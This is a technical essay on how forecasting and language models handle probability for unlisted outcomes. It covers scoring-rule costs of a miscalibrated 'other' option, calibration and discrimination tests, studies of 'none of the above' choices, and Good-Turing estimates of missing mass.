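Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast gives Smith 45%, Jones 35% and "other" 20%. Then a popular mayor enters the race, which is four times as likely if neither Smith nor Jones goes on to win as if one of them does. Multiplying the 20% by four and rescaling the total to 100% gives Smith 28%, Jones 22% and "other" 50%. Without "other" on the list, Smith starts at 56% and Jones at 44%, and those numbers stay the same if the mayor's entry is equally likely whether Smith or Jones wins. An evaluator who sees only that forecast can't tell whether the model has taken the mayor's entry into account.

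For questions without a reliable base rate, LEAP uses what Chen and colleagues call an unbiased and conservative prior. If that means equal shares, an added "other" option would start at 25% with four options in total and 5% with twenty, whatever the subject.

### Training can shrink the residual

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment for testing and training forecasting models, requires a probability for each option, with the probabilities summing to one. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train the open model GLM-4.5-Air. Both papers assume that the options are exhaustive. If "other" is an option, each forecast therefore includes an explicit probability for outcomes not listed separately. But *ALPHABET* reports scores for whole forecasts, so the improvement in the model's Brier score on 230 test events, from 0.731 to 0.626, doesn't show whether its probabilities for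 "other" improved.

One of the paper's mathematical results suggests how training could make those probabilities worse. In a common training method called GRPO, a model answers the same question several times, and training favors the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's advantage by the spread of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups, this division changes which forecast earns the most reward. If q(k) is the right probability for option k, training instead favors a probability proportional to

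q(k) / [σ(k) + ε]

where σ(k) is the spread of the scores when k turns out to be correct, and ε is a small constant.

Under a logarithmic score, variation in a model's answers can change its score substantially when an unlikely option occurs. If a model's answers for "other" range from 2% to 15%, its scores when "other" occurs range from −3.9 to −1.9. If its answers for the favorite range from 55% to 65%, its scores when the favorite wins range from −0.60 to −0.43.

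Suppose the right probabilities are 60% for Smith, 25% for Jones and 15% for "other", and the spreads are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Ignoring ε, training would favor 73% for Smith, 20% for Jones and 6% for "other". If the spreads were in a different order, training could raise the probability of "other" instead.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the division were more confident and less well calibrated than models trained without it, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. The paper doesn't report whether the more confident models gave less probability to residual options such as "other".

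### What a wrong residual costs

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score as the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. The best possible score is 0, and a forecaster who gave that outcome 0% would score minus infinity. The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best average score by reporting their real beliefs.

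Suppose "other" occurs on 15% of questions, but a model always gives it 3%. Its probabilities for the named outcomes are in the right proportions to one another, so each is too high by the same factor, 0.97/0.85. Compared with a calibrated forecast, the model's average loss per question is

0.15 × ln(0.15/0.03) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.97) = 0.241 − 0.112 = 0.129 nats

The model scores slightly better than the calibrated forecast on the 85% of questions where a named outcome occurs, and much worse on the remaining 15%. The table shows how much the scores of two models differ from the calibrated forecast's score. This model gives "other" 12 points too little, and the second gives it 12 points too much.

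| Probability given to "other" | When a named outcome occurs | When "other" occurs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (too low) | +0.13 | −1.61 | −0.13 |
| 15% (calibrated) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27% (too high) | −0.15 | +0.59 | −0.04 |

Giving "other" too little probability increases the loss about three times as much as giving it too much by the same number of percentage points. But this added loss is easy to miss in a small test. On ten questions, there is about a 20% chance that "other" never occurs, and the model that gives it 3% would then score better than the calibrated one.

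Metaculus rescales the log score so that a forecast with equal probabilities on all options scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. If "other" occurred on a question with eight options, a forecaster who had given it 3% would score about −69, and one who had given it 15% would score about +9.

The same mistake is even harder to see in the Brier score. If an event in Prophet Arena had an "other" market, a 12-point error in either direction would add 0.12² = 0.0144 to that market's expected score. Prophet Arena averages the score over all the markets in an event, and there are about 53 of them on average. In an event of that size, the error on "other" would add less than 0.0003 to the event's score.

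### Data that could supply the missing figures

Polymarket's trading records could show how much probability the market gives to "other". *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) uses transactions from November 2022 to March 2026, groups the yes/no markets that belong to one event, and adds up their Yes prices. A researcher could use the same grouping to find events with an "Other" market, record its price on a fixed date before the event ended, and count how often it resolved Yes. To measure the chance that the winner was not yet listed, the researcher would also need to know which candidates were named on that date. A winner whose name was assigned to a placeholder later would count as unlisted.

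Subtracting the named candidates' prices from 100% would be less reliable. In the football match from Prophet Arena, the prices were about 74% for Real Madrid, 15% for a draw and 14% for Al Hilal. They add up to 103%, so subtraction would give "other" a probability of −3%, when the list was complete and the correct value was 0%. An error of that size matters a lot if the true probability of "other" is only a few percent.

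The task data released with Forecast-Dojo are a good starting point for studying models, since they include resolved Polymarket events with several options. Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events from this collection and tested on another 230. Both sets include yes/no questions, and only events with a residual option would count here. The test set has 797 combinations of event and date, but these are not independent tests because an event has the same outcome on every date.

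Smaller errors take more events to detect. If "other" occurs in 15% of 100 independent events, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, which is small enough to show that a model's forecast of 3% is too low. If "other" occurs in 5% of events, showing that the same forecast is too low would take roughly 475 events. The models should also make their forecasts without seeing market prices. Prophet Arena's prompt includes the latest price for each outcome, so the probability a model gives "other" could be copied from the market.

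Human forecasts could come from Metaculus multiple-choice questions that include "other". The site's question groups, which collect separate questions on one page, are less suitable because their community forecasts don't have to sum to 100%.

Prediction markets could also provide a version of the fault-tree experiment. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) notes that one platform may list every candidate while another groups the unlikely ones into a single "other" contract. The price of that contract should equal the total price of the same candidates on the first platform. A researcher could give a model both lists and compare its probability for "other" with the total it gives those candidates when they are listed separately.

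## Does the probability left for unlisted outcomes track how often they occur?

A researcher could use resolved forecasts to compare how often "other" comes true with the average probability a model gave it. But the two could match even if the model gave "other" the same probability on every question, so the researcher also has to check whether the model tended to give "other" a higher probability on the questions where it came true.

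### Two tests

A model is calibrated, in the simplest sense, if the average probability it leaves for unlisted outcomes equals the share of questions whose true answer is unlisted. It also discriminates between questions if this probability is higher on those questions than on the rest.

Suppose the right answer is absent from 25% of a set of lists, and a model gives "other" 10% on average. That average is 15 percentage points too low, so the model fails the calibration test. It can still pass the discrimination test if it tends to give "other" a higher probability when the right answer is absent than when it is listed. The table compares four invented models, including two with that 10% average.

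| Model | "Other" when the answer is missing | "Other" when the answer is listed | Average | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 4% | 10% | fails | passes |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | fails | fails |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | passes | fails |
| D | 70% | 10% | 25% | passes | passes |

I would rather have model A than model C, even though C's average is exactly right. Anyone with some lists whose answers are known could discover that 28% from model A means the answer is missing, and then use that on new lists. Model C gives every list the same number, so no rule could use it to tell which lists lack the answer. But a test that only counts which option each model ranks highest would not detect model A's ability to make this distinction if the best named option always had more than 28%.

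Matching the average is also a weak form of calibration. When model D gives "other" 70%, the answer is always missing from the list, so 70% is too low for those lists, and the 10% it gives "other" on the remaining lists is too high. A stricter test would compare probability with frequency at each level of probability, as Kadavath and colleagues did in their plot for "none of the above".

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For a residual probability r, it is

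AUROC = P(r on a missing-answer list > r on a complete list) + ½ P(the two are equal)

where each list is drawn at random from its group. Suppose two missing-answer lists get 28% and 3%, and three complete lists get 4%, 2% and 1%. Of the six possible pairs, the missing-answer list has the higher number in five, so the AUROC is 0.83. Model A scores 1 and model C scores 0.5, the same as chance.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the same measure to compare a decision model's confidence in its correct and wrong answers. Real models can do well on this measure and still be poorly calibrated. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.811 for Microsoft-Decision-1, but an expected calibration error of 0.331. The model's probabilities were far too high, but they still tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

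The closest real case to model A for a residual option comes from *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), which gave Jev 100 arithmetic problems. Jev was right 99% of the time when the answer was on the list, but picked "NONE" only 7% of the time when it wasn't. When the option was labeled "Other" or "None of the above" instead, Jev picked it 9% and 6% of the time. Yet "NONE" often had a higher probability on the lists without the answer than on those with it, though still lower than that of a wrong number. The paper therefore looks at choosing "NONE" whenever its probability passes a threshold, even if another option is more probable. This can help only if the probability of "NONE" distinguishes lists without the answer from lists with it. Lowering the threshold catches more missing answers but also causes more false alarms, so both error rates matter.

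### Confidence when a video question has no right answer

*When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined models' probabilities as well as their choices on questions about videos. The models received frames from a video along with a written question. In one question, about a video's genre, the correct option describes a news report on the history of Christmas decorations. The researchers removed the correct option from every list and tested three conditions. In the first, "None of the above" replaced it. In the second, "None of the above" wasn't listed, but the prompt told the model to reply with it if no option was correct. In the third, the prompt gave no hint that the correct answer could be missing.

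The table shows results for six of the eleven models tested on Video-MME, a standard set of video questions.

| Model | Original questions right | Picked "none" from the list | Replied "none" when told it could | Objected without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL 7B | 64.3% | 40.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9% | 33.9% | 43.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.5% | 25.4% | 11.8% | 0.1% |
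| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 0.7% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 65.3% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on a second set of questions, EgoSchema, at 60.6%. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

#### The probabilities

The team then compared six models' confidence when the correct answer was listed and when it was removed. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, after rescaling the listed options' probabilities to sum to 1. The two distributions overlapped heavily for all six models. Both Gemma models had confidence near 1 on the great majority of questions, whether or not the correct answer was listed. Munot's decision models also stayed fairly confident on lists with no correct option.

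The probability of "None of the above" was close to zero on most questions, while the wrong option that the model chose usually had a high probability. The paper shows these results as histograms without averages, but the average for Gemma 3 12B can be roughly estimated. If its confidence was near 1 almost every time, its average probability for "None of the above" must have been close to the share of questions on which it picked that option, about 25%. A calibrated average would be 100%, since the correct answer was missing from every list.

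A model isn't told when all the right answers have been removed, and "none of the above" may seldom have been correct in its training data. That could justify giving the option a low probability on a question the model can't answer, but not a probability near zero when the video clearly rules out every other option.

This study can't measure discrimination, which is whether a model gives "None of the above" more probability when the right answer is missing, because it never offered that option on a list that included the right answer. The near-zero probabilities might have been even lower on complete lists, as they often were for Jev in arithmetic. This comparison would be easy to run by replacing a wrong option with "None of the above" on the same questions.

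#### Position and knowledge

Models often favor certain positions on a list, so the team tested one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, with "None of the above" in each of the four places and the other options shuffled. The model picked it 18.2% of the time in first place, 27.6% in second, 29.6% in third and 24.0% in last. No position came close to solving the problem. The option was also last in the main test, where the model picked it 17.4% of the time, so the order of the other options probably has some effect. The team counted only the model's choices and didn't report how the probabilities changed.

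Nine models were more likely to pick "None of the above" on questions they had originally answered correctly, with odds 2.7 to 5.5 times as high as on the other questions. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the reported odds ratio and totals imply that it picked the option on about 23% of the questions it had got right and 5% of those it had got wrong. So even when the model had chosen the correct answer from the original list, it usually did not pick "None of the above" once that answer was removed.

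Showing models more frames of the video made them more accurate on the original questions but less likely to pick "None of the above" when the correct answer was missing. Gemma 3 12B picked it on 30.9% of questions with 8 frames, 29.2% with 16 and 25.4% with 32. Repeating the last of the 8 frames to make 16 gave 30.5%, so input length probably isn't the main cause of the drop. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra frames make it easier to match an option to the video but don't make models check whether any option is right.

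Asking the models to check each option before answering helped more, raising Qwen3-VL 8B's rate from 17.4% to 48.2% and InternVL3.5's from 13.6% to 25.7%. It also lowered accuracy on the original questions by 2 to 3 points. The paper doesn't report whether the probabilities became better calibrated.

### A hidden "unknown" in true/false answers

Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, argues that the decision model Jev holds a residual probability on true/false questions that its output format leaves out. The argument is based on 365 questions with exact probabilities, made from 92 problems by presenting the same numbers in different forms, such as prose, tables and counts. In one example, a collection has 800 objects called zors and 200 called nifs, and Jev judges the statement "The sampled object is a zor", which has a probability of 80%.

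Jev answered each question ten times in each of three formats. "Noul" returns a probability that the statement is true. "Choice" divides the probability between the options "False" and "True". "Score" divides it over ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true", which Porcedda turned into an average between 0 and 1. The study's measure is soft accuracy:

soft accuracy = 1 − |Jev's probability − exact probability|

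All three formats should have given the same result, but only Noul and Score came fairly close to the exact probabilities. Choice leaned heavily toward "True".

#### The inference

Porcedda explains the difference by supposing that Jev has three shares of probability, T for true, F for false and U for unknown. Choice has no place for U, so Jev drops it and rescales the rest:

P(True in Choice) = T / (T + F) = T / (1 − U)

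Nobody can observe these three shares directly. Porcedda takes T to be the Score average, μ, and assumes that the unknown share follows a flexible curve:

U = μ^α × (1 − μ)^β

Fitting the curve to Jev's answers gave α = 0.530 and β = 1.011. For a statement with a Score average of 0.40, U is 0.367 and F is the remaining 0.233. Dropping U and rescaling gives 0.40 / 0.633, so Choice should return about 63%. Across all the questions, the formula accounts for 83% of the variation in the Choice probabilities.

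The formula gives two ways to correct a Choice probability. The first is to invert the formula, which turns 63% into 40%. The second is to keep the unknown share and report an interval from T to T + U, which here is 40% to 77%.

| Jev's answer | Mean soft accuracy | Median soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.764 | 0.771 |
| Choice, corrected to one number | 0.880 | 0.903 |
| Interval from T to T + U | 0.931 | 0.978 |
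| Score | 0.886 | – |
| Noul | 0.918 | – |

The main result is that the median rises from 0.771 to 0.978, but the two numbers measure different things. The interval gets full marks if the exact probability falls anywhere inside it, and its average width is 0.292. Porcedda warns that a wider interval is easier to satisfy and should be reported with its width. If the exact probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an interval of about 35% to 65% for every question would have a median of about 0.90.

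The like-for-like improvement is from 0.771 to 0.903. Even that correction has a mean of 0.880, slightly below Score's 0.886 and well below Noul's 0.918. A user who wants an accurate probability for a true/false statement could ask in the Noul format instead.

#### A simpler account

The same curve can arise without any hidden third answer. Suppose that Choice exaggerates Jev's probabilities and also leans toward "True":

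log-odds in Choice = 1.2 + 1.45 × log-odds in Score

In the formula, 1.2 is the lean and 1.45 is the exaggeration. With these values, the formula stays within 2 percentage points of Porcedda's curve at every point.

| Score average | Hidden "unknown" share | Choice, by Porcedda's formula | Choice, by lean and exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 14% | 12% |
| 25% | 36% | 39% | 40% |
| 40% | 37% | 63% | 65% |
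| 50% | 34% | 76% | 77% |
| 75% | 21% | 95% | 94% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% | 99% |

Both formulas have two adjustable numbers. The second was chosen to follow Porcedda's curve, not fitted to Jev's answers, so the match doesn't prove the second formula right. It does show that the curve's shape isn't evidence for an unknown share in particular. Porcedda's significance test doesn't show which formula is right either, because it compares the unknown share only with no distortion at all. Porcedda says the results indicate a hidden third truth value but don't prove one.

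The row for 50% gives a reason to prefer the simpler explanation, that Jev leans toward "True". If Jev were unsure whether a statement was true or false, its uncertainty should reduce both shares, and an even split would stay even after the unknown share was dropped. Porcedda's formula gets to 76% only by taking the whole unknown share out of "false", whereas a lean toward "True" explains the 76% directly. It would also fit Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests, in which Jev said yes too often and hardly ever used an "Unknown" label.

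Two further tests, which Porcedda does not report, could help separate the accounts. Reversing the order of "False" and "True" would show whether the lean comes from position, and adding "Unknown" as a third option would show whether Jev gives it close to the predicted share.

The unknown share, if it is real, describes Jev's knowledge rather than the probability of a third outcome. Every statement in the dataset is either true or false, so a third outcome occurs 0% of the time, while the unknown share averages 29%. The share could still justify abstaining. Porcedda gives an example in which a wrong action costs 100 and passing the question to a person costs 45. Software should act as if the statement is true when given the raw 63%, and as if it is false when given the corrected 40%. When given the interval from 40% to 77%, it should pass the question on, because either action could cost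 more than 45 on average. But U is calculated from the Score average alone, so it can't identify doubtful questions any better than that average can.

### A residual category for unmatched phrases

Another 2026 paper, Dixon's *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, starts from the probabilities of whole phrases and groups phrases that mean the same thing. In its medical example, a model gives 45% to "urgent review", 15% to "immediate escalation", 25% to "routine follow-up", 10% to "insufficient information" and 5% to other responses. The first two phrases both mean that the case is urgent, so that state gets 60%. The 5% for other responses goes to a residual category called "unexpressed".

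The method then records the unexpressed 5% separately and rescales the rest. The urgent state goes from 60% to 63%, routine to 26% and insufficient information to 11%. These are still probabilities of what the language model will say. A final step adjusts them to match a reference model, which calculates the probability of each state from the same evidence without using the language model. This adjustment could change the three figures to 51%, 48% and 1%.

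Dixon also works out how much harm the rescaling can do. If e is the total error from grouping phrases wrongly and measuring their probabilities wrongly, and the matched phrases cover at least a share m of the probability, then

total error in the rescaled probabilities ≤ 2e / m

provided that e is smaller than m. With e = 0.03 and m = 0.80, the limit is 0.075. With m = 0.20, it is 0.30, because dividing by a small number magnifies the same mistakes. A large unexpressed share is therefore a reason to distrust the rescaled probabilities, and Dixon recommends withholding them when the limit is too high.

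The method did well in a controlled test of two small OpenAI models. Dixon fitted the adjustment on 240 scenarios with exact probabilities for three states, then tested it on 100 new ones. The average error was about 0.04 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions, and regions designed to contain the exact answer 90% of the time contained it 94% and 90% of the time. The method needed the adjustment, because the spread of a model's unadjusted probabilities over phrases had almost no correlation with the true uncertainty about the state. The adjustment raised that correlation to 0.74.

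But these results barely involved the probability left for unlisted outcomes. The models could reply only with one of three codes, and the probability outside those codes never exceeded 0.0000002. The reference probabilities also covered only the three states and summed to one, so the true state was always on the list. Testing whether the leftover probability tracks how often unlisted outcomes occur would require scenarios in which none of the listed states is true.

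Even then, the unexpressed share would have the same weakness as off-list mass, because it depends on how a model words its answer. For example, a model could describe an unlisted condition as "urgent review", which matches a listed state.

Some of the probability may also be missing only because the provider didn't return it. Dixon's companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), treats unreturned probability as missing information, not as evidence of zero. If the returned phrases give the urgent state 55% and another 10% is unaccounted for, the accurate result for the urgent state is a range from 55% to 65%. Assigning the whole 10% to "other" would be as arbitrary as dividing it among the named states.

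### The Good-Turing estimate

Statisticians can estimate the missing mass, or the total probability of outcomes not yet seen in a sample, without listing those outcomes. The standard estimate comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces it to their codebreaking in the Second World War. The formula is

estimated missing mass = number of items seen exactly once / sample size

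Suppose a garage has records of 20 cars that wouldn't start. Eight had a flat battery, four a failed starter motor and three an empty tank. The other five each had a fault that appears only once in the records, such as a failed immobiliser. The Good-Turing method uses the share of cars with such one-off faults, 5/20, to estimate the chance that the next car will have a fault that isn't in the records, which is about 25%.

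This works because a record removed at random from the pile can stand in for a new car. Its fault is missing from the other 19 records if it is one of the five unique ones, which happens 5 times in 20. Strictly, this gives the chance of a new fault after 19 cars instead of 20, but the difference is usually small.

With only 20 records the estimate is rough, and an error of about 10 percentage points either way would be ordinary. Larger samples are much more reliable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a limit of e^(−ε²n) on the chance that the true missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more, where n is the sample size. For a gap of 10 percentage points, the limit is less than 1 in 20,000 with 1,000 records. With 20 records it is 82%, which is too high to be useful.

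#### When the sample comes from a model

Now suppose we ask one language model 20 times why a car won't start, and 5 answers again appear once each. The formula still gives 25%, but this estimates the chance that the model's next answer will be one it hasn't given yet, not the chance that the car's real fault is missing from the 20 answers.

The probability left for unlisted outcomes can be very different from how often they occur. A model that answers "flat battery" all 20 times has an estimated missing mass of zero, even if the fault is the immobiliser. Sampling more randomly usually produces more unusual answers, which raises the estimate even though the faults are no more or less common than before. The estimate also depends on how the researcher groups answers. If "dead battery" and "flat battery" each appear once and aren't grouped, they count as two unique answers and add 10 percentage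 points.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, make the same distinction in a different setting. They collect short instructions that improve a prompt, some of them suggested by a language model, and estimate how many useful ones they haven't found. Their formula for the number of unseen items is

f₁(f₁ − 1) / [2(f₂ + 1)]

where f₁ is the number of items seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. In the garage example, f₁ is 5 and f₂ is 0, which gives 10 unseen faults. That tends to be an underestimate, since a sample contains little trace of very rare items. Spangher and colleagues state that their figures cover what their own sampling process has not yet drawn, and not what no process could ever find.

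A model's missing mass, the probability it gives to answers outside a sample, would match the world's only if the model gave each cause about as often as that cause occurs. Researchers could check whether the missing mass is still useful by sampling 20 answers to each of many questions with known answers, then estimating it for each question. Calibrated estimates would average out to the share of questions whose true answer isn't among the 20, and estimates that discriminate would be higher on those questions than on the others. I expect the estimates to be better at discrimination than calibration, because a model that keeps changing its answer is probably less likely to have found the right one.

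#### Facts that appear once in training

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the Good-Turing idea to a model's training data instead of its answers. They want to know how often a model will produce plausible falsehoods, which is how they define hallucinations. Their main example is birthdays, because you can't work out one person's birthday from other people's.

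The singleton rate is the share of training examples that concern a person whose birthday appears exactly once in the data, leaving out examples that answer "I don't know". By the Good-Turing estimate, this is also roughly the chance that the next example would give the birthday of someone who isn't in the data yet. A model has no information about such a person's birthday, so a guessed date is right about once in 365 tries. But a model trained to imitate the data will still give a date about as often as dates appear in the data. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least about 20% wrong after this first stage of training.

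The exact result has three corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the number of wrong answers available for each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, a hundred million examples give a lower limit of about 18%. One million give about 8%, and ten thousand give a negative number, which rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, so the limit can't be much higher.

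The δ term explains why hallucination isn't inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because it doesn't imitate data in which people usually give a date. Further training can move a model toward answering "I don't know", so the theorem applies most directly to models that have had only the first stage of training.

This missing mass concerns facts that are absent from the training data, not answers that are absent from a list. If a question about an obscure person's birthday lists every date in the year, the right answer must be there. The model should give "none of the above" zero probability, but it should abstain if it can't tell which date is right. Albert Einstein's birthday, 14 March, appears many times in the training data. If a list of dates leaves it out, a model that knows the date should give "none of the above" a probability close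 to 100%.
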